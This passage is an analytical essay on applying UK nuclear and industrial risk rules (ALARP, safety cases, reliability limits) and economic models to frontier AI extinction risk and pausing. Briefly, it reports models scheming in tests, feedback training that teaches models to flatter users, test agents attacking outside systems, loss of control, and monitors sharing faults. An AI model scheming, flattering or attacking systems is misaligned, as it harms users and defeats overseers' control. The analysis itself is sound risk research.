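The claim is more plausible if ALARP is a matter of judgement, which is mainly how ONR treats it. Even if the stakes are infinite, a developer has a finite list of further measures to consider. HSE regards a risk as ALARP once neither its inspectors nor the operator can identify another measure that looks reasonable. The developer can then stop, but the remaining risk could be of any size, and a developer with few ideas would stop sooner than one with many. The upper limit is meant to rule out such cases, but Feakins and colleagues leave it out of their argument about infinite severity.

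### How much economists would spend

Economists have tried to work out a sensible amount using only the interests of people alive today. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagined a society that spends part of its income on prevention for ten years and then faces a single chance of extinction. If it spends x, that chance is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

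where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could remove, and α is how quickly money removes it. In the main case, δ₀ is 1%, money could remove half of it, and a full year's GDP would get rid of half of that removable part. Jones valued an American life at $10 million, about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. Money also becomes more valuable in the model as people give up more of it, so the best amount to spend can never exceed society's whole income.

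In Jones's main case, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When he ran the model 10 million times with randomly varied assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was low or the spending did little to reduce it.

The 15.8% figure looks too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income. After allowing for ageing and discounting, he values a life at roughly 120 years of income, so lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about 0.4 years of income, a quarter of what it costs. The model seems to measure spending in ten-year periods and the value of life in single years. If both were measured in years, the first dollar spent in the main case would yield about 42 cents of benefit,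 and it would be best to spend nothing. The 15.8% figure would be right if the extinction risk were 10%, or if it were 1% with a disproportion factor of 10.

Jones also gives a rougher calculation that avoids this problem. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or about 6% of American GDP per head every year for 20 years. It would be worth paying up to that much to remove the whole risk, and less to remove only part of it.

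In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley applied the cost-benefit test that American agencies use for road safety and pollution rules to a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion, and assumed it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted by 7% a year for ten years, they are worth $646 billion, which is well above the cost even without a disproportion factor or any value for foreign lives. At the 1.5% rate that HSE uses for health and safety benefits, they would be worth about $1.1 trillion.

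Shulman and Thornley deliberately avoid relying on the value of future generations. They think a government that treated the loss of those generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept this.

Their result is weaker evidence about AI than about catastrophes in general. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, and much of the rest would pay for protection against pandemics. They also support the 0.1-point reduction with a thought experiment, in which readers imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Jones likewise had to assume how well prevention would work.

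### Measures whose effect nobody can estimate

Developers can often measure a safeguard's effect in tests. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reduced a model's scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. But nobody knows how much a tenfold improvement in tests lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and the formula requires that number.

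HSE's inspectors face a milder form of this problem at chemical sites, where estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. They lean towards caution. If serious harm is plausible and the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a measure with confidence, the operator should adopt it as long as it looks reasonable at first sight. For an AI developer, this would mean adopting a £100 million safeguard unless the developer could show that it did almost nothing to reduce the risk.

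That is a sensible default for cheap, harmless precautions, but it works less well for measures that might backfire. ONR warns that a safety system can create a new danger if it goes off by mistake. AI safeguards can have side effects too. Feakins and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes harmful output less likely but may also teach the model to flatter its users. If developers can't tell whether a measure would raise or lower the risk, a rule that favours adopting it doesn't help them decide.

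The default also doesn't help a developer choose between safeguards when it lacks the staff to implement them all at once. HSE recommends a sensitivity analysis, which means varying the uncertain numbers to see whether the decision changes. For extinction risk, the plausible values of Δp might run from zero to several percentage points. An analyst could find that the decision changes at some point in that range and still not know whether the true value is above or below it.

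### When there is no good practice to copy

HSE says in *Expert guidance on risk management* that its detailed ALARP guidance is meant for work that is too unusual to have established good practice, or that carries a risk of disaster. Frontier AI fits both descriptions. ONR says that in novel cases good practice is usually only a starting point, and that operators should compare their options more rigorously.

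Common practice among AI companies today would not automatically count as good practice. ONR's definition requires a practice to be good enough to make the risk ALARP, and a practice could fail that test even if every company in the industry followed it. If all developers left out a cheap and effective safeguard, each would still have a duty to adopt it.

Feakins and colleagues would like AI to have industry standards like those carmakers follow, in which the level of protection depends on the hazard. They acknowledge that AI does not yet have standards from which developers could derive detailed safety requirements. Until it does, developers have to argue for each safeguard from first principles.

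### Whether stopping counts as a measure

HSE's guidance is ambiguous about whether shutting down counts as a measure for reducing risk. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's now withdrawn advice on major chemical sites, said that an operator could nearly always do something more "without shutting the plant down completely". This suggests that inspectors did not regard closure as an ordinary precaution. But ONR prefers removing a hazard to any other measure, and it counts the profit lost during a shutdown as a cost, so the formula can be applied to a temporary stop as it is to other measures. If ONR judges the risk from an ageing facility to be intolerable, it expects the operator to stop running it unless there is no safer alternative.

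Suppose that delaying a new model by a year would cost its developer £50 billion in profit, and that the safety work done in that year would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in a million. The limit on cost for a reduction of that size is £160 billion, so the developer would have to delay. Even a reduction of 1 in 3.2 million would be enough. If a pause counts as a risk-reduction measure, developers would have to pause under almost any serious estimate of extinction risk.

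A pause must reduce the risk, though. If the developer then releases the same model with the same flaws, the pause has only delayed the danger, and a rival might release something just as dangerous in the meantime. The case for pausing is strongest when the developer has specific work to do, such as finishing a test or fixing a known fault.

The formula also leaves out most of the losses a pause would cause. ONR counts only sacrifices that fall on the operator, which for an AI company would include its lost profit but not the harm to patients who wait longer for a new medicine. That omission matters little when a power station closes for a week of repairs. In a long halt to AI development, the benefits lost through delay could be the largest loss, and an ALARP calculation that excluded them could require a pause that leaves people worse off. ONR believes that it has no legal authority to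 weigh considerations such as national defence or "keeping the lights on". A regulator with similar powers over AI could order a short delay to fix a fault, but could not decide whether anyone should build the technology at all.

### What a developer's ALARP case would contain

Operators of nuclear sites write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Its example objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below 1 in 10 million. That is 100 times stricter than HSE's criterion for 50 deaths would be if it were extended to 1,000 deaths with a slope of -1, meaning that the allowed chance falls in proportion to the rise in deaths.

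A developer might still have reasonable measures left to take after showing that a model meets such an objective, so the risk would not necessarily be ALARP. An ALARP case would also have to list the measures the developer rejected, with the cost and estimated effect of each and the reason for rejecting it. It would record the remaining risk, who accepts it and what would trigger a review.

Feakins and colleagues think the list should cover a model's whole life. They criticise existing work on AI safety cases for concentrating on tests just before release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test flights end without a crash. An AI developer's list would therefore start with choices about training data and model design, then cover security, who may use the model and how the company monitors it.

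Their own example shows how an inspector might use such a list. A model learns about chemical and biological weapons from its training data, and they say developers can't remove all of this material because there is too much data. They then turn to later safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. An inspector who followed ONR's guidance would first ask what it would cost to remove part of the material and how much that would help.

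Many people worry that ALARP lets companies stop reducing risk too early. The company usually knows the most about the costs and has the most to gain from calling them disproportionate. Buhl and colleagues report a related criticism, that safety cases can create false assurance because good ones are so hard to write and check. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision.

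Defenders of ALARP can reply that the rules already guard against this. The operator has to prove that a cost is grossly disproportionate, and the regulators do not accept a cost-benefit calculation alone. ONR will not let such a calculation justify an intolerable risk. New knowledge can also reopen a decision years later. People in the nuclear industry often complain of the opposite problem. The government and the regulators recognise in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* that uncertainty can add cost and delay to projects.

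The reply is convincing for nuclear power because the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can reject a weak safety case and a court can decide whether the operator has broken the law. If an AI developer writes, reviews and approves its own safety case, it can stop reducing the risk once it is satisfied with its own argument.

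## Counting the benefits of AI and the cost of delay

ALARP tests safety measures, and the tolerability of risk framework has no method for measuring the benefit of the activity itself. In 1992 HSE observed that someone who steps off a pavement into traffic usually believes that some benefit outweighs the danger. An industry that endangers other people needs a more explicit test than a pedestrian's belief.

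The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations underlie most countries' radiation laws, relies on three principles. Two of them, a limit on the dose any one person may receive and a duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, resemble parts of HSE's scheme. The third, justification, rules out any practice that exposes people to radiation unless it does more good than harm. Hospital X-rays usually pass, because a diagnosis is worth more to the patient than avoiding a very small risk of cancer. International safety standards treat radioactive material in toys and jewellery as unjustified, because the benefit is trivial.

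Applying this principle to frontier AI would require adding up AI's likely benefits and comparing them with the harm it might do. But the principle only covers whether a practice is justified, and much of the dispute about AI is over timing. A powerful system might do more good than harm if released today, and more good still if released in two years.

### What people expect to gain

Supporters of AI claim three main benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), suggests that superintelligence could also protect humanity from other dangers by helping governments avoid wars and counter new biological weapons.

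The medical benefit is the easiest to put an upper limit on. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, so medicine could save at most that many lives. Nobody knows what share of those deaths AI would prevent, or how soon. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of human-level AI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach most of the world.

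Estimates of economic growth from AI are mostly assumptions. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and economists who model AI often assume a much higher rate, such as 10%, to see what would follow. AI's protection against other dangers is even harder to estimate, because experts disagree about how likely those dangers are without AI, and Bostrom accepts that AI could make some of them worse before it reduces them.

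In most cases a delay would postpone these benefits without destroying them. If a cure for Alzheimer's disease arrives in 2036 instead of 2035, the people it would have helped in the meantime lose out, but later patients still get it. If a jump in annual growth from 2% to 10% comes a year late, people reach each level of income about ten months late. A permanent ban or human extinction would lose the benefits for ever.

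### Growth against extinction

Before his work on safety spending, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for growth. The paper appeared in an economics journal the following year. In its simplest model, each year of running an advanced AI makes people 10% richer and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society can switch the AI off at any point and keep what it has gained. It should continue as long as

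g/δ > v(c)

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today, since they value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money. Here g/δ is 10, so society should stop when v reaches 10.

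How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, and if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, and society should never switch the AI on.

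Jones's fuller model replaces the yearly risk with a single chance of extinction at the moment people adopt AI, and compares adopting it with never having it. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
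| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite income adds little once γ reaches 2. At that value, an average American already has six-sevenths of the greatest well-being that any income could provide. Ordinary growth would eventually supply some of the missing seventh, and after discounting, that gain is worth about half of the full seventh. Gaining the other half would justify at most a 7% chance of extinction.

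Longer lives don't lose their value in this way. In the model, halving the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With Jones's discounting, that makes the future worth about a third more. A gamble for that gain breaks even at a 25% chance of losing everything, which is why all the figures with a lower death rate are above 25%.

Jones finds the results for γ of 1 or less unappealing, because they imply that infinite income would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Economists usually assume a higher value. But even a 1.9% risk, taken in a single year, is 190 times the 1 in 10,000 that HSE allows for a member of the public. AI could therefore satisfy the principle of justification and still carry a risk far above HSE's upper limit.

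Comparing AI now only with no AI ever also makes the acceptable risk look higher than it would if people could wait. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk cannot fall any further. Tom Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of pausing. After he corrected a coding error in 2025, pausing was the better choice in some versions of the model.

### What people alive today would gain

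Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, since everyone alive today will die within decades unless medicine improves dramatically. He thinks people who compare it to Russian roulette have chosen the wrong analogy.

His simplest calculation gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, and so live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

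(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a cut-off of 33%.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it halves each year, the best wait is 2.6 years. Very slow progress also favours an early launch in most cases, because waiting barely reduces the risk. He expects the fastest progress once researchers have a finished system to study, so he often favours developing human-level AI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely. When tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, he prefers basing the release date on their results.

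The short waits come partly from an unrealistic death rate. In the model, 1 person in 40 dies each year, which gives everyone an average of 40 more years. The actual figure is about 1 in 130. Using the actual rate and holding it constant lengthens the eight-month wait to about 11 years. In practice the wait would be somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

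The larger limitation, which Bostrom states in his title, is that he counts only existing people. He also says the analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is one of the existing people with something to gain, but at 58 he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

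### The price of waiting one year

A small example shows how much safer a delay must make AI to be worthwhile. Suppose that AI would prevent half of all deaths as soon as it was released, and that a government is considering whether to delay it by a year. The delay would cost about 31 million lives. An AI catastrophe that caused extinction would kill 8 billion people. Waiting therefore saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

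31 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.39 percentage points

or about 1 in 260. If AI would prevent every death, the break-even point is 0.78 points, and if it would prevent a tenth of them it is 0.08. A high risk of catastrophe lowers these figures, because the cures save nobody if the launch goes wrong.

Counting years of life instead of lives can also lower the break-even point. Many of the people who die in a given year are old. If AI medicine gave each of them ten more years, while extinction would take 40 from the average person, the break-even point would fall from 0.39 to about 0.1 points. If AI could make old people young again, they would lose as much by dying as anyone else, and the break-even point would stay at 0.39.

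These sums leave out income, which Jones's model includes. Suppose the alternative to adopting AI now is adopting it a year later with no risk, rather than never adopting it. For 10% growth, the highest risk worth taking then falls from 35% to 0.7% when γ is close to 1, and from 4.9% to 0.2% when γ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the figure for a γ of 2 falls from 29% to 0.6%. These drops are large because most of the benefit in Jones's original figures came from having AI at all, and a short delay gives up very little of that.

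### Counting future generations

Counting people not yet born lowers the break-even point in the one-year example. If 100 billion of them would otherwise live, which is roughly 750 years of births at the present rate, extinction would end or prevent 108 billion lives. The delay would still lead to only 31 million deaths, because people born after it ends get the medicine anyway. The break-even point would drop from 0.39 to 0.03 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,500. With 10 trillion future people, it would be about 1 in 320,000.

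If future generations count, even a very long delay could be worthwhile, as Bostrom himself showed in 2003. But other causes of extinction then matter more too. Suppose that nuclear war and pandemics together carry a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, which a successful AI would remove. A year's delay then adds 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk, and is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by about 0.13 points. The size of the future population hardly affects this comparison, since extinction is equally bad whether AI or a virus causes it.

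Jones found that greater concern for the future can favour taking the gamble. Lowering the discount rate cut the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when AI brought only infinite income (with γ at 2), but raised it from 30% to 91% when AI also halved the death rate. Refusing AI in the second case would leave every future generation with shorter lives, which is a very large loss if future people count almost as much as present ones. The result has little bearing on a delay of a year or two, because those generations would still get their longer lives afterwards.

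### Whether a delay would reduce the risk

All of these calculations need an estimate of how much safer AI becomes when developers have more time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a laboratory that, at full speed, uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for paying customers. In this scenario, AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. Gan took both figures from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also ran the model with a 25% risk.

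More safety research can reduce the risk of catastrophe without delaying capabilities. In Gan's main case, the laboratory diverts computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, while the models are still weak. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting estimate. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service, and every new capability arrives on time.

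Taking the computing power from capability research instead has mixed effects on safety. It gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but people spend longer exposed to each generation of imperfect models. Halving the share for capability research postpones the end of the 18 months by only about four months, because the laboratory's computing power keeps growing. Whether customers or capability researchers should give up the computing power depends mainly on how much of it could serve customers once the research is finished.

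Gan's model assumes that safety research works, so its numbers are not evidence that it does. The size of the assumed effect comes from a judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. That 35-point reduction is about 90 times the break-even point in the one-year example, though losing control of AI would not necessarily kill everyone. A pause at the start also exposes people to much less risk than one near the end, because in Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the danger per month rises about 250-fold over the 18 months.

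The real problem also involves more than a single laboratory and a regulator. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which helps it to win, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects winning to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

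If that is right, regulators cannot treat a company's willingness to build AI as evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks, even for the company itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms and finds that at intermediate levels of danger they could settle into either racing or holding back. Faster safety research doesn't remove the possibility of a race. Firms might therefore need an agreement or a law to hold back, even if both would prefer to.

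### The argument over pacing

In September 2026, Amodei made the case for slowing AI development. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, and researchers could have learned little from studying them. Two developments changed his mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been speeding up the work of building its successors. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

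Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, because safety researchers can learn so much from today's models. His plan has three steps: companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the speed of development, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic, Amodei's company, has committed to the first step. It would probably gain if its competitors had to slow down too, but people elsewhere in the industry share his concern. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that staff at the leading laboratories had asked the American government to help build the means to slow AI if necessary.

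The case against slowing AI starts with the people who would die waiting for its benefits. If the promised cures are real, those deaths are certain, but slowing may not reduce the risk. Work might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI would make a sudden, dangerous advance when the pause ended. A government strong enough to enforce the pause could become oppressive. A temporary pause might also turn into a permanent ban. A 1% chance of such a ban would add 0.1 percentage points to the break-even point if living without AI for ever were a tenth as bad as extinction.

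Bostrom lists all these dangers but assigns them no probabilities. Most are reasons to design a pause carefully, and several apply less to a slowdown in which research continues. The possibility that the work moves elsewhere is more serious, because a delay could then raise the risk, and people would lose AI's benefits during it without gaining any safety. Amodei has a similar worry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he rejects stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

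### Values and facts

These models disagree partly about values. Bostrom's main results leave out future generations, while Jones includes them but discounts their welfare. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's risk is the same. He notes that many people see extinction as worse, and adopting that view would lower his cut-offs. The value of γ is partly a factual question, because economists can study how people trade money against risk, but nobody has faced a real choice between enormous wealth and extinction.

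Those values matter a great deal when the choice is between AI now and no AI ever, where Jones's cut-offs run from about 2% to 95% and Bostrom's reach 97% and higher. They matter much less for a one-year delay. For γ from 1 to 3, with or without longer lives, Jones's assumptions give a break-even point between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points. Counting future generations lowers it, unless AI would remove some other large danger.

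Whether a short delay is worthwhile usually depends on the factual questions. If the chance of extinction from AI is 25% and a year of safety work removes a tenth of that risk, waiting lowers it by 2.5 percentage points, which is enough to justify the delay on any of these assumptions. If the chance is 0.1%, a year's delay can't lower it by more than 0.1 percentage points, and most people who count only those now alive should prefer to go ahead.

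People who agree that AI should slow down can disagree about how long safety research will take. Amodei hopes that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

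## Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe

Limits, safeguards and delays all depend on how likely a catastrophe is. Engineers estimate this for nuclear power stations with probabilistic safety analysis (PSA), which calculates the chance of a rare accident from the chances of the more common failures that would have to happen first.

### How engineers estimate the risk from a reactor

A PSA begins with a list of "initiating events" that could eventually lead to a release of radioactivity. Engineers use event trees to trace the possible consequences of an initiating event, depending on which safety systems work, and fault trees to trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They plot many thousands of these sequences of events for each design.

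They then estimate the probability of each step, mostly from records of how often similar parts have failed elsewhere. HSE gave a simplified example in 1992. Suppose the main pumps that supply water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years, and the system that should then shut the reactor down fails once in 100,000 demands. The chance of both is

1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 million a year

Nobody could wait long enough to observe an event that rare, but engineers can observe pumps failing and can test shutdown systems.

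Multiplying failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent. Suppose that two emergency pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail once in a million demands. If both pumps need the same electricity supply, and it fails once in 10,000 demands, both fail about once in 10,000 demands. HSE's assessors might therefore insist that one pump run on electricity and the other on steam.

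Engineers have reasonable data on human slips and lapses, but much less on serious misunderstandings, such as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, when operators misread the signals and suspended the emergency cooling. HSE argued that because such errors are rare, there is at least an upper limit on how much they add to the risk.

The last step is to allow for whatever the analysis has missed. HSE's 1988 document put the chance of an uncontrolled release at about 1 in a million a year, then widened this to between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. In 1992 HSE judged that good design could keep the effect of overlooked faults and unquantified human error below a factor of ten, because safety systems built for foreseen failures also deal with many unforeseen ones. It still warned readers not to take a total of 1 in a million literally. The figure meant that an accident was roughly a hundred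 times less likely than a familiar danger such as dying in a car crash.

### What is missing for AI

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic harm from AI is that analysts can't list the events whose probabilities they need to estimate. A nuclear reactor has one main hazard, the radioactive material in its core, and engineers know where it is, but a general-purpose model might cause harm through almost anything that people do with a computer.

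Failure data are also missing. AI companies publish many test scores, but *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that these don't measure how likely a system is to work correctly, without unacceptable side effects, over repeated use. A reliability claim needs a definition of failure, documented evidence, and a description of the operating conditions, which for a chatbot include anything users might type.

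A pump may wear out at random, but AI systems, like other software, fail because of design faults that remain in every copy until someone fixes them. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) concludes that methods built around random hardware failures are unsuited to software and even less suited to machine learning. A thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake, so an analyst can't safely multiply their failure rates as if the copies failed independently.

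Without these inputs, nobody can justify a factor of ten, or any other, to account for what the analysis has missed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the speed of technological change, which has left the field without a stable scientific consensus.

### The most that regulators will believe about software

HSE faced a small version of this problem when computers began to control reactors and shut them down. Even a simple program can receive too many different inputs for engineers to test them all. They can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be incomplete. HSE therefore held in 1992 that one failure in 10,000 demands was the best anyone could justifiably claim for safety software.

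More than thirty years later, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) sets the same limit for any single computer-based safety system. ONR expects operators to claim no better than about three failures in ten demands unless they have a robust justification. To claim greater reliability, up to that limit, an operator must show that it produced the system to a very high standard and have an independent team examine it. Where the most important safety functions need several different systems and one uses a computer, ONR expects another to work without a computer.

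Very small failure probabilities are hard to demonstrate by testing. If a system fails with probability p on each demand, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below a limit L, a tester needs about 3/L tests without a failure. That is 30,000 tests for a limit of 1 in 10,000, and 2.4 trillion for 1 in 800 billion, the strictest extinction limit derived from HSE's work. The tests would also have to be a fair sample of the situations in which the system might cause extinction, and nobody knows how to construct such a sample.

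ONR's figure is per demand (each time the system is needed), whereas the extinction limits are per year. A reactor seldom needs an emergency shutdown, but a system that monitors AI might be needed much more often. If it had to block 1,000 dangerous actions a year and missed one in 10,000, it would miss about one every ten years.

A developer could use several layers of protection, but a flaw they shared would limit how much they reduced the risk. Three independent layers that each failed once in 10,000 demands would all fail together once in a trillion demands, which would meet even the strictest limit if a dangerous situation arose once a year. But if the layers shared a flaw with a one in a million chance of defeating all of them, the chance of all three failing would be about one in a million. ONR tells its inspectors to be wary when an operator combines modest claims for several computer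 systems, because it is hard to tell whether one fault could defeat them all. AI safeguards seem especially prone to shared faults when one model monitors another that learned from much the same data.

*Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) argues that the statistical basis of language models cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. This is too broad as an objection to statistics, since PSA is itself statistical and ONR recommends statistical testing. The difficulty is using a feasible number of tests to show that the probability of failure is very small in conditions the tests may not represent.

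### When the argument itself may be wrong

A developer might try to show that the risk is tiny by argument instead of by testing. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identified a problem with all such arguments, which they applied to the safety of particle colliders. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance if its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

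P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The second half of the formula is then 1 in 1 million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Allowing for flawed arguments could greatly raise estimates of AI risk. Buhl and colleagues' safety-case objective is a yearly chance below 1 in 10 million of an AI system killing 1,000 or more people. If a developer's argument for meeting that objective had a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of such an event, the overall yearly chance would be about 1 in 100,000.

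Flawed arguments are common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many errors never lead to a retraction. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Ord and colleagues suggest estimating an argument's reliability by multiplying the chance that its theory is adequate, the chance that its model is adequate given the theory, and the chance that its calculations are correct. For AI, the theory is the weakest part, because nobody can reliably predict how a trained model will behave in unfamiliar situations. If the theory had a 50% chance of being adequate and the other two parts 99% each, the argument would have about a 49% chance of being sound.

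An error could also mean that the risk is lower than the report claims, but Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They think safety arguments are still useful despite this problem. A second, independent argument helps a great deal, because both would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be wrong. Two arguments about an AI model are often not independent, though, since both may assume that the model behaves in use as it did in tests.

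The correction hardly changes larger estimates. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% would barely need to adjust it for a one in a thousand chance of error. But near-certainty of disaster deserves the same suspicion as near-certainty of safety, because an error in the argument for disaster would usually mean the risk is lower.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

Nobody can calculate the risk of extinction from AI, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 10% for a second question, about the chance that people would fail to control AI and suffer the same outcome as a result. The second figure should have been no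 higher than the first, because losing control is only one way for AI to cause that outcome. Different respondents answered the two questions, but a gap this large suggests that many had no settled number in mind.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, exchanged arguments for months. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, these estimates are about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 a year. HSE's limit for a member of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, falls between them, so whether AI would exceed it depends on which group is right. Both estimates are millions of times higher than 1 in 800 billion.

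The institute later brought together a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics, but after discussion their median estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were still 20% and 0.12%. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years, and that skill may not extend to forecasting extinction. Many in the tournament also underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Experts may instead overestimate the risk, because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers.

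Freitas-Groff (2023) instead used reference classes, estimating the risk from AI by how often comparable things have led to disaster. The estimate depends on what one considers comparable. AI looks safe when compared with earlier inventions, none of which has caused extinction, but much more dangerous when compared with the arrival of a more capable species.

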